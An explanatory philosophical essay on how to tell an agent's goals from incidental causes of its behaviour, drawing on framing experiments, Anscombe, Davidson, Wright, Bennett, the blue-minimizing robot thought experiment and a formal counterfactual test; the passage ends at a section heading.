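# How to tell an agent's goals from the other causes of its behaviour

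## The task: what an agent acts for and what merely moves it

Goal attribution means working out an agent's goals from what it does. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a rat, a firm or, on some accounts, a machine. Its goals are the outcomes it acts to bring about, whether for their own sake or as steps towards something further. Philosophers of action, decision theorists and psychologists who study animal learning have all proposed ways of finding an agent's goals. All these methods face the same difficulty, which is that a great many things change what an agent does and most of them are not goals. Tiredness may lead a shopper to buy more chocolate than she otherwise would, but she does not buy it in order to be tired.

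Tversky and Kahneman (1981) illustrated the difficulty in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and a separate group read descriptions in terms of deaths.

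| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | A: 200 people live. 72% chose it | B: one chance in three that all 600 live, otherwise nobody does. 28% chose it |
| Deaths (155 people) | C: 400 people die. 22% chose it | D: one chance in three that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do. 78% chose it |

If 400 of the 600 die, 200 live, so A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Tversky and Kahneman call the two problems "effectively identical". Yet 72% of people chose the sure programme when it was worded as A, and only 22% when it was worded as C. Each person saw only one version, so the figures do not show which people would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, at least about half of the people would choose the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal as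 students.

The wording influenced which programme people picked, but nobody picked a programme in order to change the wording, and no programme could have changed it. The wording was an incidental driver, meaning a cause that changes what an agent does but that the agent isn't acting to affect.

One might draw a gloomier conclusion, that people so easily swayed were not really trying to save lives at all. A little arithmetic shows why that is too quick. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers; the simplest one here gives 200 survivors the number 200 and 600 survivors the number 600. On the standard model of choice under risk, an agent multiplies each number by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. Write u(n) for the utility of n survivors. Someone who strictly prefers A to B must have

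u(200) > ⅓u(600) + ⅔u(0),

and someone who strictly prefers D to C must have exactly the reverse. No utility function over survivors satisfies both. That is the sense in which the pattern is inconsistent. But on the simplest rule both sides come to 200, and the agent is indifferent. A person who cared about nothing except the expected number of survivors could let the wording tip the balance each time and lose nothing by it. So the reversal is compatible with a perfectly sincere goal of saving lives.

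Tversky and Kahneman instead explain the choices with prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point, and each additional life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. If the reference point is that everyone dies, saving 200 people for certain seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. If it is that everyone lives, losing 400 for certain seems worse than a two-in-three chance of losing 600. The wording helps to set the reference point in an early phase of the choice, before the person weighs the options, and the person never assigns a value to the wording itself.

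The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz tentatively suggests that framing effects are failures to process information properly rather than failures of decision making. He also sees a problem with this idea, since working out how desirable an outcome is may already be part of practical rationality. We don't need to settle the question to attribute goals, because the wording is not one of the agent's goals on either view.

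### Mental causes

Philosophers had met a related problem a generation earlier. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe tried to say what makes an action intentional by examining the question "Why did you do that?" and the answers people give. Only some answers give a reason for acting, and an answer can fail to give one even when it is true and the speaker is sure of it. Suppose a man knocks a cup off a table and, when asked why, says he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. His answer explains why he jumped, but he did not jump for the sake of the face or anything else.

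Anscombe calls this "mental causality". Such causes are easy to confuse with reasons because the man knows both directly. He does not need to watch himself or run an experiment to find out what made him jump. Mental causes can also produce voluntary actions. For example, someone may pace up and down because martial music excites him. The music causes his pacing, but it is not what he paces for, as warmth would be if he paced to keep warm.

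She also distinguishes mental causes from the objects of feelings. A child asks about a scrap of red cloth on the stairs, mishears his nurse's answer, "a bit of satin", as "a bit of Satan", and is terrified. He is afraid of the cloth, but the nurse's remark caused his fear.

Some incidental drivers are mental causes in Anscombe's sense, but the disease study shows that others affect an agent without the agent noticing them. The man at the table can report the face, but the respondents couldn't report the effect of the wording, because each saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with. If an interviewer had asked why they chose the gamble, they would presumably have talked about the 600 people.

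According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, the dominant position is that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is a kind of causal explanation. This view is usually traced to Donald Davidson's argument about the word "because". If it is right, reasons are not separate from causes, and the task is to identify which of an action's causes bear on what the agent was acting for.

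### Three kinds of reason

Part of the confusion comes from the word "reason", which can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes them using the example of Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has falsely persuaded him that she is unfaithful.

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Othello has no normative reason to kill Desdemona. A motivating reason is what the agent takes to count in favour of the action, and in the light of which he acts. Othello's is Desdemona's infidelity, which never took place. An explanatory reason is whatever explains the action, whether or not it justified the action or guided the agent. The fact that Othello believes Desdemona was unfaithful is an explanatory reason. It differs from his motivating reason because, when he resolves to kill her, he is thinking about what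 he supposes she did, not about his own state of mind.

A motivating reason, or "consideration", is not a goal. Othello's goal is to kill Desdemona and so repair the reputation he believes she has damaged. Her supposed infidelity is a consideration that, in his eyes, counts in favour of pursuing that goal. He cannot act in order to bring the infidelity about, because he believes it has already happened.

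The same sorting works for the disease study. Saving lives is the goal, or at least the obvious candidate. The odds attached to each programme are considerations. For most respondents, the wording is only an explanatory reason. But suppose a respondent notices that the question puts everything in terms of deaths, infers that the writer wants people to gamble, and gambles to please the writer. The wording is then a consideration for this respondent, but it is still not a goal, because the respondent is trying to please the writer, not to change the text.

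### One act, two explanations

A broader doubt is that talk of goals may be only a stopgap, which a full physical account of an action would make unnecessary.

Suppose a person posts a comment in an online discussion. One explanation is that she decided to, because she thought two other people were talking past each other and wanted to clear it up. Another is that the laws of physics, applied to the earlier state of her body and surroundings, led to those keystrokes. Both are true, just as a chess commentary and a description of how the pieces slid across the board can both be true of the same game. *Thou Art Physics*, an essay published on the web forum LessWrong, argues that physics includes our decisions and does not explain them away.

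People make mistakes when they confuse the two answers. She can have been acting for something even if physics accounts for every movement of her fingers, because her deciding is one of the things physics accounts for. But even a complete physical account would not show her goal on its own. A complete account of a respondent in the disease study would include the ink on the questionnaire and the thought of 200 survivors as links in one chain of events, but nothing in it would mark the survivors as what the respondent cared about. To identify the goal, an observer also has to ask how the same physical system would have behaved if things had been different.

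### Dependence, models and interventions

One example can illustrate all the terms needed to discuss questions of that form. Mara opens the window of a stuffy office because she wants the room to be cooler.

If the room had been cool, Mara would have left the window shut. Her action therefore has a first-order dependence on the temperature, meaning that it would have been different if the temperature had been different. But if she noticed the heat only because a colleague was fanning himself with a folder, her action also has a first-order dependence on the folder, just as the choices in the disease study had one on the wording. First-order dependence alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a goal from an incidental driver. Second-order dependence is more demanding and concerns what she would have done if opening the window had heated the room instead of cooling it.

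To work out such things, an observer needs a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how each is determined by others. A model of the office might contain the window's position and the temperatures inside and outside, with a rule that an open window brings the room closer to the outside temperature. A fuller model would add a rule for when Mara opens the window.

An intervention sets a variable, or the rule that determines it, from outside to see what else changes. A caretaker who screws the window shut sets a variable, while one who fits a second pane behind the first changes a rule, because the window still opens but opening it no longer cools the room. If Mara learns about the pane and stops opening the window, that is good evidence that she had been opening it to cool the room. If she keeps opening it, perhaps she liked the street noise or had got into the habit.

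Interventions matter because watching alone can mislead. Mara opens her office window on hot days, so the window tends to be open when the room is hot. An observer who only recorded this, and didn't know how windows work, might conclude that she opens the window to heat the room.

### What a good test must do

A test for goals has to exclude incidental drivers, as the disease study shows, and a surprising number of natural ideas for a test fail to do this. For example, a test that looks for whatever makes a difference to the choice would pick out the wording in that study, which made a difference of fifty percentage points.

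The test also has to allow for actions that fail. An angler who catches nothing was still trying to catch fish, so the goal can't be inferred from the result alone. People can even choose against their own goal without noticing. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people a pair of decisions to make together. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Only 3% of respondents chose that pair, while 73% chose the worse one. When 86 other people saw the same pairs with the sums already done, all of them chose the better one. The most natural reading is that both groups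 wanted more money and that the layout of the problem kept most of the first group from choosing the better pair. It would be a mistake to infer from their choices that they wanted to lose $10.

An observer needs the same tolerance for false beliefs. In a 1979 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man orders a gin and tonic, but the glass in front of him contains petrol. If he drinks, he does so to get a gin and tonic, although drinking from that glass cannot give him one. Philosophers dispute whether he has a normative reason to drink. Objectivists say that only the facts count, while perspectivists say that a reasonable mistake can supply a reason. An observer can identify the man's goal without settling this dispute, but must consider how the man thinks the outcome depends on what he does. An observer who considered only the actual contents of the glass would infer the wrong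 goal, or none.

Finally, the test should work on agents that cannot answer questions. Anscombe's "Why?" works well for adult speakers, but a rat cannot reply to it. Even with people it misses a lot, since no respondent in the disease study could have reported the effect of a wording he had never seen varied. This requirement makes the previous one harder to meet, because the observer has to infer both the beliefs and the goals of such an agent from the same behaviour. A strange goal with ordinary beliefs can produce the same movements as an ordinary goal with strange beliefs.

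The simplest test to try against these requirements is whether the action happens because of its effects. A stricter one is whether the choice changes with how the outcome depends on it. Experimenters can test this by changing the outcome, or the action's effect on it, and watching the behaviour. Causal models then help to separate final goals from means and side effects. These methods all rely on claims about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, which become problematic when the action is already determined or when the agent has not worked out everything that follows from its beliefs. The last problem is that, even after an observer has dealt with these difficulties, two different goals may still fit everything the agent did.

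## Check whether the action happens because of what it brings about

Perhaps the most natural test for a goal is whether the action happened because of what it would bring about. Mara opened the window because that would cool the room, so a cooler room was her goal. Nobody in the disease study chose a programme because of any effect the choice would have on the wording, so changing the wording was nobody's goal. The test gives the right answer in both cases, but whether it helps in harder ones depends on what "because" means, which philosophers have disagreed about for more than sixty years.

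### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose Tom visits his aunt in hospital. He is fond of her and wants to cheer her up. He also knows that she is rewriting her will, and he would like to inherit her house. Even though he is aware of both reasons to go, he may have gone only to cheer her up. We could therefore know everything Tom wanted and believed without knowing which of these reasons he acted on.

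Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) rests on cases of this kind, in which someone has a good reason to do a thing and does it, but for the sake of something else. Davidson claimed that when someone acts because of a reason, the reason is a cause of the action. By a reason he meant a favourable attitude towards some outcome, together with a belief that the action would or might promote it. If Tom went to cheer up his aunt, then his wish to cheer her up and his belief that a visit would do so were among the causes of his going, but his wish for the house was not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson thought that only causation could account for the difference between the many reasons a person has and the one he acts on.

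Many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. As *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts, they would have denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites the decision as a cause of the kneeling. One of their arguments was that causes require laws, and no law connects having certain wants and beliefs with always acting in a certain way. Davidson agreed that there are no such laws in the vocabulary of wants and beliefs, but held that the same events fall under laws when described in physical terms. Another argument was that giving a reason merely redescribes the action, as when we redescribe signing a cheque as paying the water bill. Alston (1986), in *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions*, thinks Davidson disposed of this argument too. We can redescribe an event by mentioning its cause, as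 when we say that the wind blew the door open.

These replies show that reasons could be causes, but it is less clear that they must be. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* points out that a causal theorist still has to explain why Tom acted on one reason rather than the other, and argues that this requires the idea that one reason moved him more strongly. Opponents of the causal theory can use that idea too, though they would then have to say what "more strongly" means if not greater causal influence. Davidson's argument therefore looks more like a challenge to them than a refutation.

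### The climber whose hands slipped

Davidson himself gave the best-known counterexample to a simple causal test in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hands loosen.

The climber's case meets every condition of the simple test. He wanted to be rid of the weight, he believed that letting go would achieve this, and the want and the belief together caused him to let go. But he did not let go in order to be rid of the weight, or for any other purpose, just as Anscombe's man had no purpose in jumping when he saw the face at the window.

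Philosophers call such a route from reason to movement a deviant causal chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives two more examples. In the first, a waiter intends to startle his boss by knocking over a stack of glasses, but the thought of alarming such a bad-tempered man unnerves him so much that he staggers into the stack by accident. In the second, Betty shoots at Jughead, intending to kill him, but misses widely. The bullet dislodges a branch and releases a swarm of hornets that sting him to death.

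It is doubtful that Betty killed Jughead intentionally, which is a problem for anyone who wants to define intentional killing. Her goal is still clear, because she fired in order to kill him, and that would have been true even if the bullet had hit nothing. The climber and the waiter are harder cases for goal attribution, because the accident comes between the mental state and the movement, so the movement itself has no goal.

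Davidson's later theory requires a person's reason to cause an intention, and the intention to cause the act, each "in the right way". Requiring an intention rules out the case of the climber, who never decided to let go, but not that of the waiter, who intended to knock the glasses over. Ruling out the waiter's case depends on the phrase "in the right way", and Davidson thought that no armchair analysis of that phrase was possible or necessary. He may be right, but the phrase doesn't help an observer. To know whether the waiter's intention caused his stagger in the right way, she would already have to know whether he staggered in order to knock over the glasses.

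A rule against any intermediate steps between the intention and the movement would exclude every movement, because signals always have to travel down nerves and muscles have to contract. A rule that allows those steps but excludes panic needs some further principle to justify it.

The content of an agent's thoughts does not supply that principle. The philosopher Fred Dretske compared mental causes with a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. The sound breaks the glass, whatever the lyrics mean, whereas the content of a person's beliefs and desires does seem to affect what she does. But content also affects what the climber does. He panics because of what he is thinking, and would have kept his grip if he had been thinking about something else.

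A better repair, which John Bishop developed in *Natural Agency* (1989), requires the details of the movement to depend on the details of the intention. The waiter would have staggered in the same way if he had meant to knock over only the top glass, whereas a waiter who knocks glasses over on purpose moves differently if he means to hit only one. This requirement is not quite sufficient. A surgeon could read a paralysed patient's intentions and move the patient's arm by remote control to match them. The movement would fit the intention perfectly, but it is doubtful that the patient would be moving his arm.

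Alston argues that an intention guides an action as well as starting it, and he complains that the usual causal account includes only the start. An agent acting on an intention monitors the activity and corrects it when it goes off course. Alston discusses a man who believes he will inherit a fortune if he kills his uncle. The thought agitates him so much that he drives badly and kills his uncle by accident. If the uncle had stepped aside, someone trying to kill him would have swerved after him, but this driver would not have. Guidance is harder to find in very quick actions, such as snapping one's fingers to attract attention, because they are over before the agent can correct them.

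None of these repairs is widely accepted as a complete definition, but goal attribution doesn't need one. Unlike "in the right way", sensitivity and guidance are things an observer can look for in what the agent does.

### Purpose as basic

Other philosophers instead conclude from the climber example that the repairs keep failing because explaining an action by its purpose is not a kind of causal explanation.

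On George Wilson's 1989 account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, "Mara opened the window in order to cool the room" means that she directed her act at cooling the room. Someone who says she did it because she wanted the room cooler mentions the desire to indicate that end, not to name a cause. Scott Sehon also rejects the reduction of purposes to causes. The climber presents no difficulty for this kind of view, because he didn't direct the loosening of his hands at anything.

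Brian McLaughlin reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If Mara opened the window in order to cool the room, then she was trying to cool the room by opening it. Opening the window was that attempt, or part of it. A cause must be distinct from its effect, so the attempt cannot have caused the opening, and an explanation that cites the attempt is not causal.

Causal theorists object that such accounts leave out what people want from an explanation. Alston holds that someone who asks why a man got up early wants to know what led him to do that rather than anything else he might have done. Bridges rejects this demand in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’* (2023). He argues that to give someone's reason for acting is to give the end she acts for, and that often there is nothing more to give. If a woman says she is driving downtown to get a haircut, she has told us her reason. We can also ask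 why she didn't take the train, but her first answer wasn't defective for leaving that out.

This seems right about the haircut, but it doesn't help with Tom. We want to know which of two ends he went for, when he wanted both and believed that the visit would serve both, rather than why he went to the hospital instead of the cinema. Saying that he directed the visit at cheering up his aunt states the answer without telling an observer how to find it. Sehon, roughly, looks for the purpose that makes the best sense of what someone does, including what they would have done in somewhat different circumstances. Both he and a causal theorist would ask whether Tom would have gone if his aunt had already signed the will, so the two sides can look for the same evidence even if they disagree about what purposes are. Abraham Roth has suggested that an explanation can be causal and purposive at once,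 as when we say that an organism did something because it needed water, and mean both that the need triggered the behaviour and that satisfying it was the goal.

### Taylor and Wright

The theories so far start from the agent's mental states, but Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) starts from the relation between behaviour and its result. Taylor proposed that behaviour has a purpose when it occurs because, in that situation, the goal requires it. So a fact about what the behaviour would lead to explains why it occurs.

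Larry Wright gave the idea its best-known form in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). According to Wright, an agent does B for the sake of G if and only if

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Wright's "tends to" covers more cases than Taylor's "required". If two paths lead equally quickly to a stream, neither is required, but a thirsty deer can still take one of them for the sake of the water.

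Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, treats the two accounts as one. Ordinary causes are events or states, but here the cause of the behaviour B is itself a causal connection, the one from B to the goal G. This removes the old worry that a goal lies in the future and so cannot cause something now. A cat's capture of a bird at noon cannot cause the cat to creep at five to twelve, but the tendency of creeping to lead to captures already exists at five to twelve and can cause it.

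Ruth Millikan doubted that such a truth could cause anything. She proposed that the second condition should refer to the past, so that B occurs because earlier instances of B led to G. Koons replies that the tendency is a standing fact about what leads to what, rather than a fact about the present moment, and that standing facts can figure in causal explanations. He adds that on Millikan's view nothing has a function the first time it appears. A newly invented gadget that works as designed would have no function until its success led people to make more of them. This result would be worse for goals, because people often have a purpose in doing something they have never done before.

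When a cat stalks a bird, creeping low through the grass tends to bring it within pouncing distance, so Wright's first condition holds. There is good evidence that the second holds too, because the cat changes course if the bird hops behind a bush and stops creeping if the bird flies away. The creeping also flattens the grass, but the cat creeps in the same way across a patio, where there is nothing to flatten, so it isn't creeping because of that effect. Wright's conditions therefore let us tell from the cat's behaviour that its goal is to reach the bird, not to flatten the grass.

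A stone rolling downhill meets the first condition, since rolling tends to bring it to the bottom. But its weight and the slope make it roll, so it fails the second. If a deep hollow halfway down would keep it from reaching the bottom, the stone still rolls just as before. It then stays in the hollow, although climbing a few inches would let it go much further.

### Searches that cannot succeed and loops that nobody intended

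Suppose a cat waits at a mousehole, but the mouse died yesterday. The cat is waiting to catch a mouse, but its waiting doesn't tend to bring that about, so Wright's first condition seems to fail. Israel Scheffler had raised this objection against an earlier theory in 1959, and philosophers call it the problem of the missing goal-object.

A defender of Wright can answer that waiting at mouseholes tends to result in catching mice, even if this hole is empty. That answer is reasonable for the cat, but it doesn't work for an explorer who sails in search of the fountain of youth, because no kind of voyage tends to lead to it.

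Some actions also fail because the method could never have worked. Suppose Reggie chants over his lottery ticket because he thinks that chanting will make it win. Chanting never affects lottery draws, yet Reggie is plainly chanting in order to win. The man with the glass of petrol falls in between. Drinking what a barman serves after an order for gin and tonic tends to get a person gin and tonic, but drinking petrol doesn't. He does both at once, so the verdict depends on how the observer describes the act. The observer gets the right verdict by describing the act as the man himself thinks of it.

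In other cases, Wright's conditions are met even though there is no goal. Christopher Boorse raised this objection in 1976 against Wright's parallel definition of a function, on which a thing has the function of producing a result if it produces that result and is there because it does. In one of Boorse's examples, a scientist notices a break in the rubber hose that supplies chlorine to his laser, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break releases gas and is still there because it does, yet nobody would say that releasing gas is its function. Koons gives natural examples of the same pattern. Ice in a rock crevice can keep the crevice open and so stay in place. Fast water can keep a channel free of the silt that would slow it down.

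Andrew Woodfield responded by adding the condition that the result must also contribute to the organism's well-being. This excludes ice, which has no well-being. The condition may be sensible for hearts and wings, but it is a poor one for goals, because people pursue things that do them no good, and sometimes things they know will harm them.

Wright's conditions also count some accidental loops as goal-directed. Suppose a woman goes for a run, meaning to stop at six. Running tends to make her lose track of the time, and she keeps running because she has lost track of it. By Wright's conditions, she is now running in order to lose track of the time. But that isn't her goal, even if losing track of the time for an hour does her a great deal of good.

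### Putting the agent's belief in place of the tendency

In *Cognitive ethology* (1983), Jonathan Bennett found the source of the problem when he tried to extend Taylor's idea to real animals. He starts with the proposal that an animal has food as its goal if it dependably does whatever would bring it food, such as killing or climbing when that would lead to eating. But no animal does this. Bennett says he could arrange to feed an animal if and only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. The animal will not do it unless he somehow informs it of the arrangement. So the proposal has to be that the animal does something when it has the information that doing so would bring it food. Bennett says that such facts are "registered" on the animal, and he treats belief as a more sophisticated form of registration.

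Under Wright's conditions, altered accordingly, an agent does B for the sake of G when it takes B to be at least a possible way of bringing about G, and does B for that reason. The table compares the results of applying the two versions.

| Case | Actual tendency | Agent's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Cat at the empty mousehole | Right only if we count mouseholes in general | Right: the cat takes waiting to be a way to get a mouse |
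| Explorer and the fountain of youth; Reggie's chanting | Wrong: finds no goal | Right: each thinks his method might work |
| Man with the glass of petrol | Depends on how we describe the act | Right: he thinks he is drinking gin and tonic |
| Broken hose, ice, fast water | Wrong: finds a goal | Right: none of them takes anything to lead to anything |
| Runner who loses track of the time | Wrong: finds a goal | Right: she doesn't run because she thinks it will have that effect |
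| Climber | Wrong: finds a goal | Wrong: finds a goal |

The change deals with both the impossible goals and the accidental loops. One drawback is that an observer must now decide which things have beliefs, or at least register facts.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett argues that talk of goals and beliefs is legitimate only if it brings together a class of behaviour that no single mechanical rule covers. He would therefore reject the claim that a thermostat closes its switch because it "thinks" this will warm the room. The switch closes when the thermostat's temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, and this mechanism covers everything the thermostat does, leaving nothing for a goal to explain. He would also reject talk of goals for a chameleon catching flies, if a single mechanism turns out to tie the position of the fly to the movement of the tongue. An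 animal that runs, climbs, digs or keeps still to get food, prompted by many different sights and smells, probably meets his condition. Each episode may have its own chemical explanation, but it isn't credible that one mechanism unites them all.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objects that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still be trying to catch them. Bennett answers that such a creature may have a goal if many different clues set off its one movement. If only one clue does, he sees no strong reason to credit it with a goal. Bennett's distinction is a matter of degree, so anyone who relies on it will sometimes have to conclude that an animal more or less has a goal.

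Suppose an animal makes a certain movement whenever it meets a certain smell, the smell usually means a leopard, and the movement usually gets the animal away. The smell may simply trigger the movement, without the animal having any goal. To find out, Bennett would look at occasions when there is some other sign of a leopard, or when escape requires a different movement. If the animal still gets away on such occasions, even if only after a few trials, it is better described as having the goal of avoiding leopards.

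Another drawback of the belief version is that the observer can no longer check one of the conditions by looking only at the world outside the agent. On Wright's original version, she could study holes and mice to find out whether waiting at a hole tends to produce mice. Now she has to find out what the cat believes about the hole. It may think there is a mouse inside, or it may have no view about mice and like the warm air coming out. It was a mistake in the original version to rule out the mouse as the cat's goal just because the hole was empty, but she can't work out from the belief version alone which of these explanations is true.

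The climber is the hardest case. He passes the original version of the test, because loosening his hold would rid him of the weight and his hands slip because of that fact, since knowing it unnerves him. Replacing the fact with his belief in it changes nothing, as the belief unnerves him just as much. He differs from a climber who lets go on purpose in how he would respond to a different belief. If the deliberate climber had thought that he could get rid of the weight only by hauling on the rope, he would have hauled. The frightened climber would presumably have been just as horrified at wanting to be rid of the other man, and his hands would still have slipped.

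## Check whether the choice follows how the outcome depends on it

The contrast between the frightened climber and the deliberate one suggests a stricter test than Wright's. The tester changes what each available action would lead to, makes sure the agent knows about the change, and sees whether its choice changes to match. In the terms of the office example, this tests for second-order dependence.

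LessWrong contributors arrived at a version of this test in the summer of 2011, first while arguing about an imaginary robot and then about whether people want anything at all.

### The robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that rolls forward, sweeps a camera around and fires a laser at any part of the picture that is blue enough. Anyone watching would suppose its goal was to rid the world of blue things.

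Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. Each time the robot enters, it ignores the projector and fires its laser through the hologram. Even if the robot has a module with human-level intelligence, teaching the module how projectors work makes no difference, because nothing it learns affects when the laser fires. If someone fits the robot with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things. Alexander concludes that the robot executes its program and isn't trying to minimise anything.

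A comment beneath the essay gave a more general reason, which is that the robot's decisions do not depend on how the future depends on them. Shooting the projector would remove some blue and shooting the hologram would remove none, but this difference does not affect where the robot aims. The designers' choice of program, however, does depend on what the program would achieve. Alexander imagines that a government department built the robot to attack enemies in blue uniforms. If the enemy had worn red, the department would presumably have written a different program.

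Another commenter thought this dismissed the robot too quickly. On this view, a goal is whatever a control system holds steady, and the robot holds the number of blue objects near zero in a world where lasers destroy them. Blue objects that lasers can't destroy merely overwhelm the robot, as a strong enough heat source overwhelms a thermostat.

A thermostat corrects for draughts and sunshine, so it has something like the guidance that Alston looked for, but it fails the stricter test. If an electrician rewires it so that closing the switch cools the room, it will keep the switch closed as the room gets colder, because it responds to the temperature but not to how the temperature depends on the switch. The same commenter held that people consist of many layered control systems and drop a lower-level aim once it stops serving a higher one. A person who does that is responding to how the outcome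 depends on what they do, which the thermostat cannot do, so the two sides disagree more about the robot than about people.

### Framing, neurons and bank balances

The second argument began from the disease study. One writer asked in what sense people want to save lives if the wording decides which programme they choose, and added an argument from neuroscience. A green shirt sends far more light to the eye in sunshine than indoors, yet it looks the same because cells in the retina signal how the light differs from the local average and discard the average itself. The other senses also signal intensities relative to a reference point. The neuroscientist Paul Glimcher concluded that the nervous system nowhere encodes the objective value of the things we consume. That seemed to leave the brain unable to value objective states of the world. For example, if a shock of 140 volts would cure a man's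 illness, it was hard to see how he could want a shock of that voltage, since his nerves register only how strong a shock is relative to a reference level.

Readers replied that people care about many things their senses cannot measure. Someone can care whether he has $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank, although no nerve connects him to the bank's computers. He can care whether his wife loves him, which he has to infer from subtle signs. In the same way, the patient can read the voltage off a dial. Discarding the average light is not obviously a fault either, since people usually care about the shirt and not about how bright the day is. In response, the writer narrowed the claim to one mechanism for encoding value, so other mechanisms may still represent what this one discards.

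People can also take account of facts they don't know. One contributor pointed out that if a fact matters to an agent, not knowing it is a reason to find it out. Someone unsure of her bank balance can phone the bank. If the bank is closed, she can still make what happens depend on the balance, for instance by arranging for a payment to go through only if the account has enough money.

These replies deal with the neurons better than with the framing effect, since the wording does change what people choose. The 2011 hypothesis was meant to deal with both. Under it, something is an agent's goal to the extent that the agent tries to choose whichever action gives the most of it, given how that thing depends on the action. Respondents in the disease study consider how their choice would affect the 600 people, but not how it would affect the wording. The wording and the retina are both part of the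 route by which information reaches the choice, so they can distort the information without being goals.

Tversky and Kahneman did not test this, because they never varied what the programmes did. Still, it is hard to believe that 72% of people would have chosen the sure programme if it had saved nobody.

### An exact version

Write *a* for the agent's action and *s* for the facts it cannot observe directly. An outcome rule *f* gives the amount of the candidate goal G that each action produces, so that action *a* produces f(a, s). The agent has some information *i* about *s*. An information rule *k* gives the effect of each action on the information the agent will receive later. The choice may depend on *i*, *f* and *k*, so we can write it as

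a = C(i, f, k).

Now replace *f* with a different rule *f\**, keep *i* and *k* the same, and tell the agent. G is a goal if the agent changes its choice to one that does better under the new rule:

f\*(C(i, f\*, k), s) > f\*(C(i, f, k), s),

on average over what *s* might be, given *i*. The left side is how much G the agent gets after adjusting, and the right side is how much it would have got by carrying on as before. The inequality needn't hold for every new rule, since the old choice is sometimes still the best one. But it should hold for a good variety of them, and the agent should seldom adjust the wrong way. An agent that reliably adjusts the wrong way is probably avoiding G.

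The source of *i* is an incidental driver if the choice changes with *i* but, as long as *f* stays the same, does not change with *k*.

*Controlling Constant Programs* says that a control problem usually consists of a rule giving the outcome for each setting of the controls and a measure of how bad each outcome is. An engineer solves the problem by finding the best setting. An observer who wants to attribute a goal works in the opposite direction, starting from the settings the agent chose and looking for the measure that would explain them.

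*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. For any agent, we can define a function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the agent would do *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. Every agent perfectly maximises its own such function, including the robot that shoots at blue. The second-order test does not count this as a goal, because an experimenter cannot vary the link between the action and the supposed outcome. The outcome is just the agent taking the action, so changing what the lasers do leaves the link the same. A comment beneath *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* argues similarly that treating an action as its own goal doesn't explain why the agent chose it, because the relation between an action and itself is too simple.

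This check can also be applied to something done for its own sake, as when a woman dances because she likes dancing, because an observer can separate the dancing from the movements that produce it. On a slippery floor she would have to move differently to keep dancing, and if she does, that is evidence that dancing is her goal.

### Two doors and a sign

Suppose an experimenter hides food behind one of two doors, and a sign points to the correct door 80% of the time. A food-seeker wants the food, while a sign-follower goes to whichever door the sign points to. Both open that door and find food 80% of the time. Both would also switch doors if the sign changed, so showing that an agent's choice depends on the sign doesn't distinguish them.

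Now the experimenter rearranges the doors so that each delivers what is behind the other, and tells both agents. When the sign names the left-hand door, there is still an 80% chance that the food is behind it, but an agent has to open the right-hand door to get it. The food-seeker therefore opens the door that the sign doesn't name, and still gets food 80% of the time. The sign-follower opens the named door as before, and gets food only when the sign is wrong, which is 20% of the time. In the notation above, the food-seeker gets 0.8 on the left side of the inequality and 0.2 on the right. The sign-follower gets 0.2 on both sides, so food is not his goal.

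Next the experimenter restores the doors and makes each new sign name the door the agent didn't just open. The experimenter then places the food so that the sign is still correct 80% of the time. The agents can now control which door the next sign names, but not how much food is on offer. Both keep opening the named door, so the sign is an incidental driver for both.

Another person might like food but like reading the word "left" even more. While he can't affect the sign, he behaves just like the food-seeker. Once he can, he opens the right-hand door every time so that the next sign will say "left". From the second round on, he always opens the door the sign doesn't name and finds food only 20% of the time, because what the sign says is one of his goals.

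| Agent | Doors work normally | Each door delivers what is behind the other | Each choice sets the next sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-seeker | Named door, 80% | Other door, 80% | Named door, 80% |
| Sign-follower | Named door, 80% | Named door, 20% | Named door, 80% |
| Person who likes reading "left" | Named door, 80% | Other door, 80% | Right door every time, 20% |

The sign-follower could be a simple machine, or he might still have a goal other than food, such as obeying signs. To find out, the experimenter could announce that signs in this building mean the opposite of what they say. A guest who wanted to obey the signs would then change doors. Each possible goal needs its own test, because failing a test rules out only the goal it was designed to detect.

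### How the test differs from Wright's

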